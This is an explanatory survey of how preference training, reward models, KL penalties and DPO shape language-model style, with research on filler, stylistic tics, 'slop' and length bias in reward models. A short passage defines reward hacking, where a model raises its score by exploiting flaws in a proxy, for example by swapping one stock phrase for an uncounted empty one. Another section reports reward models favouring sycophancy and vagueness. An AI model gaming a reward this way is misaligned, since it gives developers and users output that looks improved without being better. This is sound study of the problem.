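# Training language models against filler and overused style: what reward signals and preference data can do

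## How training shapes a model's style

Training against filler means adjusting a large language model, after its main training on text, to pad its answers less and use fewer stock phrases. Filler is text that a writer could cut without losing information the reader needs. A tic is a word, phrase or construction that is harmless once but that a model uses far more often than human writers do. Most methods for reducing either come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of techniques that developers use to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. In his textbook, the *RLHF Book*, Nathan Lambert (2026) describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify.

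Suppose someone asks a chatbot why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Here is an invented answer, of a kind most users will have met:

> Great question! Bread storage touches on chemistry, convenience and everyday life. It is not just about temperature, but about what happens inside the loaf. At fridge temperatures the starch in bread recrystallises faster than it does on the counter, and the crumb turns firm. Ultimately, understanding this process can help you make more informed choices about how you store your bread.

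A plain rewrite keeps one sentence of the five:

> At fridge temperatures the starch in bread recrystallises faster than it does on the counter, and the crumb turns firm.

The other four sentences are filler, and one of them is also a corrective contrast, which states a claim by rejecting an alternative ("not just X, but Y"). The model can already produce the short version, since the long one contains it, but its training lacks a signal that makes the short version more probable than the long one.

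### Learning by imitation

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This objective does not distinguish good prose from bad. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta's research group FAIR, points out that the training text ranges from novice forum posts to expert prose, and that a model trained to continue it tends to match the quality of the text it is continuing.

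A pretrained model does not reliably answer questions either. Lambert prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a list of dated news items and a remark about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training the same base model, gave Bush's name, added the dates of his two terms in a second sentence, and stopped. Lambert presents this answer as concise, but the second sentence is arguably filler by the definition above, since nobody asked for the dates. This suggests that what counts as filler depends heavily on who is judging.

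The first step after pretraining is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with example responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss counts only the response tokens. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe later work built on, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly generated by other models such as GPT-4o. The model learns the stylistic habits in these examples along with their content.

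SFT on plain rewrites would push the bread answer in the right direction, but it has two weaknesses. First, it makes the tokens of the good answer more likely one by one, but never shows the model the padded answer as something to avoid. RLHF, as Lambert notes, works on whole responses and also shows the model which ones are worse. Second, SFT needs a supply of good demonstrations. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that these are expensive, that qualities such as tone have no single correct response to copy, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

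### From comparisons to a score

So developers collect preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. The two bread answers would make such a pair, with the plain one marked as better.

Real pairs are messier, as in an example Liu and colleagues print from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many models. Someone had asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, but opened with a caveat about its last update and added that political positions can change and that "it's always good to verify with the latest sources". The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, unsurprisingly, since Zuma had left office in 2018. But the label covers the whole response, so it counts as evidence for the caveats as much as for the correct name. Only other pairs, in which a correct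 answer without caveats beats a correct answer with them, can separate the two effects.

To get from pairs to a usable signal, the developer trains a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a single score. The usual design takes a language model, removes the part that outputs tokens and puts in its place a small layer that outputs one number. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

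P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs. The loss is about 0.13 when the model scores the winner two points above the loser and about 2.13 when it scores the winner two points below, so the second case produces a stronger correction. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses for each prompt, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs.

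This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own, and no fixed score marks an answer as well written. A score also combines different qualities of a response into one number. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues set out, the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, and fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. A feature that tends to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones can gain weight whether or not any rater cared about it.

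### Letting the model write, and comparing the results

Once developers have a reward model, they can use reinforcement learning to train the language model on its own responses instead of on examples. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each response it samples a rollout. The reward model scores the rollouts, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way to write stories and counselling replies, using 32 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt at each of 200 steps.

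"Better" here means better than the other rollouts for the same prompt. Baldo and colleagues use a variant of GRPO, an algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In this variant, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group, including the rollout itself. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the bread question and the reward model scores plain prose higher. The mean of the four rewards below is 0.5.

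| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain sentence alone | 1.0 | +0.5 | much more likely |
| The plain sentence with a grand closing line | 0.6 | +0.1 | slightly more likely |
| The full padded answer | 0.4 | −0.1 | slightly less likely |
| A padded answer with the chemistry wrong | 0.0 | −0.5 | much less likely |

The update reinforces the second rollout, even though it ends in filler, because it scores above the average of what the policy currently writes. Algorithms of this type, as Lambert explains, give every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the closing line becomes a little more likely along with the fact about starch. If filler is unrelated to reward, these changes should cancel out over many prompts, but if the two are even weakly related, the changes accumulate.

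Because rewards are compared within a group, penalizing a habit has no effect until at least one rollout in the group avoids it. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.3 from the reward of every answer that opens with "Great question!", and all four rollouts open that way. Each reward and the group mean fall by 0.3, so the advantages don't change. The same problem arises in training models for mathematics when the policy always or never solves an exercise. According to Lambert, many developers keep only exercises that the starting model gets right between 20% and 80% of the time.

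The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that Baldo and colleagues leave out. This step matters for style because it lets a trivial difference in the reward model's scores push the policy as hard as a large one. In the table, the standard deviation is about 0.36, so the best rollout ends up with an advantage of about 1.4. If four answers of nearly equal merit had rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48, the best would lead the mean by only 0.02, but its advantage after the division would again be about 1.4.

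### Staying close to the starting model

A reward model has seen a limited set of responses, and a policy that wanders far from them may find text that scores well for bad reasons. The standard safeguard is to charge the policy for moving. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Each response the policy writes has a probability under the policy and a probability under the starting model, which is usually the model produced by SFT. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model to increase its reward.

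The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes the padded bread answer four times as often as the plain one, and the plain one earns 0.3 more reward. With β at 0.1, the multiplier in favour of the plain answer is e^3, or about 20, so the best policy writes it about five times as often as the padded one. With β at 1, the multiplier is only 1.35, and the padded answer is still about three times as likely. The KL penalty discourages any change from the starting model, including changes that would remove bad habits, so a developer who wants to change the style has to weaken the penalty somewhat and accept the risk that comes with that.

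Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling rollouts. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy itself. The reward for a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the best policy's probability for that response and the starting model's, up to a constant that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Substituting this expression for the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula lets the preference pairs train the policy directly. For each pair, DPO raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, both relative to the starting model, and it makes larger updates when the policy has the order wrong. The two bread answers could be used in DPO unchanged. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less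 compute, which made it popular with open developers. Its drawback is that the pairs normally stay fixed, so new habits that the policy picks up during training are never judged.

### Why every reward for style is a proxy

All of these methods take the reward as given. In some fields, the reward is close to what the developer wants. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, describes verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known result or whether code passes its tests, and the policy may use any method to get there. These checks can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model may solve a problem correctly but fail the check because it formatted the answer differently. A person can find and fix such an error, since the right answer exists independently of the checker. Lambert reports that many developers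 of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, partly because these rewards give the policy less to exploit.

No comparable program exists for judging the bread answer. A program that rewarded low word counts would give its highest score to the single word "Starch", and one that searched for "Great question!" would miss "What a thoughtful thing to ask". Whether a phrase is filler depends on what the reader needs, which can't be determined from the text alone. In another of Lambert's examples, a user panics about a presentation the next day, and the warmer of two replies begins "That sounds really stressful". Many readers would want that sentence even though it carries no information about presentations.

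*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) classes a task as non-verifiable when its criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. The reward then has to come from human feedback, a learned preference model or a language model's annotations. *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models for open-ended writing, adds that such writing must be judged on several qualities that interact. Success on checkable tasks may not carry over to non-verifiable ones. Li and colleagues think the current focus on mathematics, code and agent tasks may even make models communicate worse with their users.

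The remaining options are proxies, measurable scores that stand in for the quality actually wanted. The score can come from a reward model fitted to raters' choices, another language model prompted to act as judge, perhaps with a written list of criteria (a rubric), or a count of unwanted phrases. Each misses different aspects of quality. Li and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on non-experts' rankings inherits those raters' limits, and so is least reliable on the expert prose that one would most like to reward. Baldo and colleagues remark that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include.

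Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy score still means better writing. Reward hacking is when the model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the proxy. For instance, if the score depends on a count of stock phrases, the model might replace "Great question!" with an equally empty opening that isn't counted.

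## What makes a pattern undesirable, and why it is hard to specify

A developer who wants to penalise bad writing must first define it. The popular word for it is "slop". *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand the term, traces it to about 1400, when it meant waste. During the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to films and other culture that they thought lazy and all alike, and people began using it for AI-generated pictures once image generators became popular. In June 2025 the Cambridge Dictionary added a sense for "content on the internet that is of very low quality", especially when AI created it.

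With a definition like that, a reader can judge a text without identifying the property behind the judgment. Kommers et al. (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that anyone will draw an exact boundary around slop, so they describe a family resemblance instead. Slop typically looks competent but lacks substance, takes little effort to make, and suits mass production. The last two properties concern how someone made the text, and a reward model has no access to them because it receives only a prompt and a response.

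### Three faults under one word

People who complain about slop may mean any of three faults, and each takes different evidence to establish. An editor can identify filler from a single text by cutting a sentence and checking whether the reader loses anything. Four of the five sentences in the bread answer are filler by this test.

A tic is visible only across many texts. "Great question!" is pleasant enough once, and a person who reads a single answer cannot know whether the model opens half its answers that way. To establish that a phrase is a tic, an analyst has to measure how often it appears in a large sample of the model's writing and compare that with how often people use it in the same genre.

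Poor thinking can survive in prose that has neither fault. Here is another invented answer to the bread question:

> Bread goes stale in the fridge because the cold air dries out the crumb, so a well-wrapped loaf will stay soft.

The claim that bread goes stale because its water escapes is short, plain and free of stock phrases, but it is wrong. The starch recrystallises whether or not the water escapes, so a wrapped loaf goes firm too. Some other plainly written texts contradict themselves or argue in a circle. People wrote texts like these long before language models existed, but a model can now turn a half-formed idea into a clean, confident page in seconds, so polish is weaker evidence that the writer took care.

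Training a model to avoid stock phrases does not make a muddled essay any clearer. It may even make things worse for readers, who have learned to treat a recognisable machine style as a warning that nobody thought hard about the content and would lose that warning.

*Science or Slop?* (2026) suggests that AI-generated research papers can differ from human-written ones more clearly in reasoning than in style. The benchmark pairs AI-generated papers with human-written ones accepted at leading venues. Binoculars, the strongest detector based on the statistics of individual tokens, told the two apart in 68.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. AI reviewers that read the full text reached 68.5% at most, while the best single measure of how a paper's reasoning fits together reached 90.5%. The token-based detector therefore missed most of what distinguished the AI-generated papers. However,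 the labels record only who wrote each paper, so some of the reasoning measure's success may come from harmless habits of machine argument.

Some benchmarks deliberately cover only part of the problem. *SlopBench* (2026) ranks models by the repeated or inflated patterns that a program can count, and excludes truth, reasoning, coherence and usefulness. A model could therefore rank well and still give wrong answers.

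The faults also overlap. In the bread answer, "It is not just about temperature, but about what happens inside the loaf" is filler, and it is also a tic if the model writes a corrective contrast in most of its answers. Cutting it does no harm. The difficult patterns are the ones that are sometimes filler and sometimes useful.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model explains a blood test over several paragraphs and ends, "In short, your iron stores are low but you are not anaemic." A patient may need that line more than everything before it, while a doctor already knows it from the numbers. The definition of filler covers this case because it depends on what the reader needs, but a scorer often doesn't know who the reader is. Sometimes the prompt helps. "What does ferritin 12 mean" suggests a patient, while "ferritin 12, Hb 135, next step?" suggests a doctor. When the prompt gives no hint, a reward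 that penalizes closing summaries makes responses better for experts but worse for beginners.

The corrective contrast is harder to specify, since people also use it to correct real mistakes. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied its Mandarin form, *bushi X, ershi Y*, in *Not X, but When*. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that a contribution to a conversation should be relevant and as informative as the exchange requires, but no more so. Take the sentence "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O". If the user has just reported that a faster CPU didn't help, rejecting the CPU addresses a question already under discussion. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, the sentence raises an idea only to dismiss it. If the answer has already ruled out the CPU, rejecting it again is redundant.

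Peng and colleagues turn this into a decision tree. An annotator first checks whether the contrast has a defect, meaning that it rejects something true, attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it, or distracts the reader. If it has none, the annotator asks three questions. Does the text really reject X and replace it with Y? Does the context give a reason to mention X? Does rejecting X add anything the text hasn't already settled? The contrast is substantive if all three answers are yes, and optional otherwise.

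The team collected 5,285 answers from five commercial models to 1,061 Chinese prompts. The models used the construction between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often per 10,000 characters as a reference set of human writing did. Of 307 model uses classified in context, 45.9% were substantive, 52.8% optional and 1.3% defective. Of 33 human uses, 63.6% were substantive and 33.3% optional. The difference in these shares is less certain than the difference in frequency, because the human sample is small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned the labels, with an audit afterwards. The models rarely used the construction incorrectly, so a grader checking for errors would pass most of the excess uses.

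A ban on the phrase would therefore remove nearly as many useful contrasts as needless ones. Judging each use in context avoids that, but it doesn't necessarily bring a model down to the human rate. The human texts contained 0.94 uses per 10,000 characters, while texts from the least prone of the five models contained 2.38. If 45.9% of that model's uses were substantive, deleting the rest would leave about 1.09, still slightly above the human figure. The human writers were answering different prompts, so the comparison is rough. But using the phrase only where the context calls for it and using it as often as people do are separate targets, and a developer may have to choose between them.

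How often a pattern can appear before it seems overused depends on the genre. In a novel, an em dash that cuts off a line of dialogue marks an interruption, so it isn't filler, and it has no bearing on the quality of anyone's reasoning. The only possible complaint is about frequency, and a frequency that would look odd in customer-service emails may be ordinary in fiction, where characters interrupt each other. Averages for a genre also hide differences between writers. Laurence Sterne filled *Tristram Shandy* with dashes, and few readers would want an editor to bring him into line with other novelists. A widely used model differs from Sterne because its habits turn up in the work of everyone who uses it.

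Asking readers which uses bother them does not settle such cases. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that two annotators seldom objected to the same uses of "rather than", although about half of the 2026 papers contained a use that would annoy a given annotator.

### What professional editors agree on

The most direct attempt to define the target is by Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. They asked 19 people who work in language technology, writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields to define slop and list its characteristics. Only 11 had met the word in connection with AI. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition, six incoherence and five low density of information. The researchers grouped the answers into three themes:

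- Information utility covers density and relevance.
- Information quality covers factual accuracy and bias.
- Style quality covers structure (repetition and templated sentences), coherence and tone, where tone includes fluency, verbosity and needlessly complex words.

Density and relevance correspond closely to filler, while factual errors and incoherence are often signs of poor thinking. Tics fit the scheme less well, because an editor marking one article can see a phrase repeated within it but not that the same model used it in a thousand others.

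Shaib and colleagues then hired professional copy-editors. Three of them, each with at least 15 years' experience, did most of the annotation. The copy-editors read news articles, some written by people and some by models, and short answers to search queries. For each text, they first said whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and labelled the faults.

The editors barely agreed on the yes-or-no question. Agreement of this kind is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is the amount by which agreement exceeds chance, divided by the most it could exceed chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Two editors who each called a random 36% of texts slop, the average rate here, would agree on about 54% of all texts by chance. The three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Kappa can understate agreement when one label is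 less common. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that is less sensitive to this, was also low, at 0.07, 0.16 and 0.21.

The editors agreed much more on which passages to highlight. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with passages marked by another. All three, for example, objected to a quotation about climate change that the article had wrongly attributed to a scientist. So the editors often found the same problem passages while disagreeing on whether the text as a whole deserved the name. They also disagreed on what was wrong with a passage. Measured by AC1, agreement was fairly high for factual errors (0.75) and bias (0.73), moderate for density (0.55) and coherence (0.51), and low for relevance and tone (0.24 each) and structure (0.15). The kappas for the same labels were all below 0.2, so even the higher figures depend on the choice of statistic.

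The problems that counted against a text depended on its purpose. In the news articles, problems of relevance, density, tone, coherence and bias predicted the overall label. In the short answers, which averaged about 55 words, factual errors and poor structure were the strongest predictors, perhaps because such short texts have little room for padding. A single set of weights for all genres would be wrong for at least one of these two.

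Shaib and colleagues also gave the editors' guide to three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. The models called between 3% and 8% of texts slop, compared with about a third for the editors, and their kappas with the editors were close to zero. This is weak evidence against the models, since the editors' kappas with each other were also close to zero. The passages GPT-5 highlighted are stronger evidence. When it searched for one kind of fault at a time, it found something in 80% of the news articles, close to the editors' 82%, but on average only 16% of the characters it marked were inside the editors' highlights for that fault. A developer who used its judgements as a reward would have penalised roughly the right articles, but mostly for text the editors had not marked for that fault.

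### How much of a preference fits into written criteria

If overall verdicts are unreliable, one response is to write better criteria. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of this approach in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They gathered 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including code, law, journalism and fiction, with records of which ones people had favoured through upvotes, acceptances or prizes. They built three predictors of those choices. The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change passes its tests. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. The third was a model trained directly on the texts and choices, which could use any pattern that improved its predictions.

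The researchers scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a favoured text above one that people passed over, so 0.5 is guessing. Whatever lies above 0.5 is signal, and the share that written criteria capture is

(AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Comparing their margins above 0.5 (0.165 / 0.292), the criteria captured about 57% of the predictable preference. Across whole fields, they captured 85% or more in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

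A longer rubric would not have helped much. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score for the Reddit stories from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that the score would level off at about 0.668 no matter how many criteria they added. They also tried better wording, stronger judges and other ways of combining the criteria, but none of these closed the gap.

When two annotators looked at texts that the full model rated highly and the criteria did not, they mostly noticed clear writing and surprising turns. In about a fifth of the texts, they noticed qualities that depend on comparison with other writing, chiefly novelty. Texts with the reverse ratings were marked by worn idioms and clichéd titles. The difficulty is the same as with tics, because a judge applying the rule "avoid clichés" to one story needs knowledge of other writing to recognize what has become a cliché.

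Spangher and colleagues then used both kinds of model to select among stories written by language models. For a prompt about a necromancer, the top story by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue and the opposite marks. Across 7,236 stories, selection by the criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while selection by the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. On average, the full model's top choice ranked at about the 70th percentile by the criteria, while the criteria's top choice ranked at about the 60th percentile by the full model. Selecting by written criteria therefore seems to lose some of the qualities that the criteria omit.

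These results offer limited evidence about training, because people did not rate the generated stories and the researchers ran no reinforcement learning. The researchers also decline to say that the gap consists of tacit knowledge, meaning things people know but cannot state. The size of the gap also depends on whose taste is measured. There was no gap for experts' lists of the best stories, which suggests that criteria may describe an editor's standards better than a crowd's. Upvotes measure popularity, which depends at most partly on freedom from filler.

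### The human rate, genre by genre

For tics there is an option that doesn't require anyone to put taste into words: count the pattern and aim for the frequency that people use. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, proposes this for the corrective contrast, which he calls by its Greek name. For a genre g, he defines an index

EI(g) = D(g) / H(g),

where D(g) is how often the figure occurs per 10,000 words in a model's text and H(g) is how often it occurs in human text of that genre. An index of 1 matches human writers, and a higher number means overuse.

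Boggia measured this in English on three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), with prompts that never mentioned the figure of speech. A program searched for "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y."

| Genre | Human writers, per 10,000 words | Models, per 10,000 words | Index | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic prose | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
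| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The models used the figure more than twice as often as human speakers in oratory, and about a sixth as often as human writers in informal answers. The excess in oratory came from the two larger models, at 37 and 46, while Haiku, at 15, matched the human level. In essays, the models' rate was 22.0, compared with 17.2 in the human essays, which come from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, so the models' rate alone would make their use of the figure seem more excessive than it was.

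Averaging over genres also hides the problem, because excesses and shortfalls cancel. The geometric mean of the seven indices is a little over 0.9, which looks almost perfectly human. Boggia avoids this by averaging the absolute value of log EI(g), so that errors in either direction add up. By this measure, the typical departure from human writing is a factor of about 1.9.

These results are preliminary. A strict correction for seven tests requires a p-value below about 0.007, and the results for oratory and informal answers are not close to that. The samples are also small, with only 21 windows of a few hundred words for the models' informal answers. If a window holds about 300 words, the models' rate of 1.3 reflects roughly one occurrence, while the human rate would have produced five. The human speeches are by Lincoln, Jefferson and other speakers of the nineteenth and early twentieth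 centuries, who may have used such figures more than speakers do today. The three models also come from one developer.

Automated counts can also be wrong. Boggia validated a separate, Italian version of the detector against 206 hand-annotated windows. Its precision, the share of its hits that were real corrective contrasts, was 0.82 on text by models and 0.17 on text by people. Models mostly write corrective contrasts in their standard form, while people use the same words for ordinary contrasts. Agreement between the two human annotators was low, with a kappa of only 0.35, so the labels used to test the detector are also uncertain.

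Nobody has checked the English detector in this way. If it had the same precision as the Italian one, the human rate in oratory would fall from 14.9 to about 2.5 and the models' rate from 33.5 to about 27, giving an index near 11. In informal answers, the corrected rates would be about 1.4 for humans and 1.1 for models, and most of the shortfall would disappear. These figures are hypothetical and ignore the contrasts that the detector misses, but they show that an error in measuring human writing can change the target as much as an error in measuring the model.

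One of Boggia's small training pilots removed the rhetorical figure almost entirely, but Boggia argues that the aim should be to match the human rate, not to reach zero. The argument is good for patterns with a legitimate use. It is weaker for filler, because people pad their writing too, and readers gain nothing from a model that pads just as much.

### Why a score for one response cannot express a rate

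Common training methods score each response separately, but a rate is a property of many responses together. At Boggia's human rate of 14.9 corrective contrasts per 10,000 words, a 500-word speech contains 0.75 on average. At the models' rate of 33.5, it contains 1.7. If the contrasts occur independently of each other, the speeches divide as follows.

| Contrasts in a 500-word speech | At the human rate | At the models' rate |
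|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 19% |
| One | 35% | 31% |
| Two or more | 17% | 50% |

A speech with exactly one contrast is about equally likely at either rate, so a judge who sees only that speech has no basis for calling contrasts overused.

A developer also cannot solve this by changing the scores, because no set of scores makes the human mixture in the table the uniquely best outcome. The average reward of a policy is a weighted average of the scores of the responses it writes, so it is highest when the policy writes only the top-scoring kind. The ideal policy therefore never uses a contrast if speeches without one score best, and always uses exactly one if speeches with one contrast score best. If both kinds tie for the best score, every mixture of them earns the same average reward.

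The KL penalty softens this because it ties the policy to the starting model's mix of responses. Suppose the developer subtracts p from the reward for each contrast, and nothing else in the reward depends on contrasts. The best policy then multiplies the probability of a response by e^(−p/β) for every contrast in it, and under the same assumption of independence, the average number of contrasts falls by that factor. Lowering the average from 33.5 to 14.9 takes p = 0.81β. But the same penalty applied to informal answers would lower the models' rate from 1.3 to about 0.6, when the rate for people is 8.2. Each genre would need its own penalty, or in some cases a bonus, which the developer would have to find by measuring the rate over many responses and adjusting. Even then, the penalty would be the same for the contrast that corrects a user's mistake about the CPU as for one that corrects a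 mistake nobody made.

A developer could target the rate of contrasts directly by scoring a whole batch of responses. The developer would then have to decide how to divide that score among the individual responses, and which contrasts to remove.

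## Which stylistic features raters and reward models favour

Preference training can remove filler only if the preferences count against it. Much of the evidence suggests that the preferences, or at least the reward models fitted to them, favour filler. The largest body of this evidence concerns length, which is easy to study because a program can count tokens.

### Length

Researchers noticed early that responses grow longer during RLHF, but most dismissed this as a side effect of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm then in common use. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference: people's ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between chatbot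 replies (RLCD).

They sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. If training had improved the writing at every length, most of the gain would appear within the bands. On WebGPT only 2% of it did, and the rest came from a shift towards longer responses. They also trained policies without any reward model, using

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|,

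which pays only for coming close to a target length. These policies beat the SFT model about as often as policies trained on a learned reward did.

| Preference data | Average tokens, before and after ordinary training | Share of reward gain within length bands | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
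| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates come from language model judges, which may favour long responses, but that bias can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged empty repetition, so the policy reached its target length by describing things more fully. Some of the added text was therefore probably useful, and length is only a rough guide to how much filler a response contains.

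The preference data favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, the correlation almost disappeared. The reward model then predicted only 52.6% of people's choices, down from 61.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the model's advantage over guessing had come from length. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

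### Corrections for length

The obvious correction is to subtract a fixed amount, α, from the reward for every token. DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, worked the penalty into its loss. If m is the winner's reward minus the loser's, with each reward expressed through the policy as DPO normally does, the corrected loss is

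−log σ(m + α × (winner's length − loser's length)).

The extra term is positive when the winner is longer, which lowers the loss on that pair, so the policy learns less from it than from a pair whose winner is shorter. At the start of training m is zero, and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α at 0.01, one of the values Park and colleagues used, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer gets a weight of 0.27, and a pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.73.

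In Anthropic's dialogue dataset, too, preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7. Yet models trained on it with ordinary DPO wrote responses about twice as long as either. Adding a length correction to DPO kept lengths much closer to those of the SFT model. A strong KL penalty also keeps responses short, but it reduces quality more. At the same average length, policies with a weak KL penalty and a length correction had win rates close to 20% better than those with a strong penalty on the dialogue data, and 15% better on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge.

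Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, correct the reward model instead. They give it two output layers, one for quality and one for length, and train the sum of the two scores to predict raters' choices in the usual Bradley-Terry way. A second loss pushes the scores apart:

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length.

This reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score doesn't correlate with length at all. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score alone. Chen and colleagues compared this method with subtracting a fixed penalty per token during reinforcement learning. Both raised the judges' scores for responses of a given length, but the two-part reward model raised them more. One difficulty with a fixed penalty is that the relation between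 reward and length shifts as the policy changes.

These methods correct for length, which only partly overlaps with filler. In the bread answer from the first section, they would reward cutting "Great question!" and cutting the sentence about starch equally per token. The rest of the reward has to distinguish the two, and a reward model may well score empty politeness above chemistry. Removing every correlation between reward and length can also remove credit for useful detail, since some questions need long answers.

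### Five features, tested one at a time

Open reward models still had a length bias in 2025. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured it alongside biases towards four other features: structure (turning prose into lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user and praising the question) and vagueness (mentioning many aspects without saying anything specific about them).

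Two natural responses differ in many ways at once, so the researchers made 100 pairs for each feature that differed mainly in that feature. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the feature, for instance with the instruction to make it longer but change nothing else, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consists of these two rewrites, so any other changes GPT-4o tends to make when rewriting should affect both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions concerned research on language technology.

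The lengthened responses are close to filler because of how they were made. Four open reward models scored them above the shorter versions in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people preferred them in only 33.7%. The models scored the response with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, and people preferred it in 20.9%, so jargon had little overall effect on the models' rankings even though most readers disliked it. The models scored the vaguer response higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings differed from the human majority's in more than half of those pairs. In one case, someone asked how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. The human majority chose an answer with technical detail, while the preference model gave a higher score to a broad overview with headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges".

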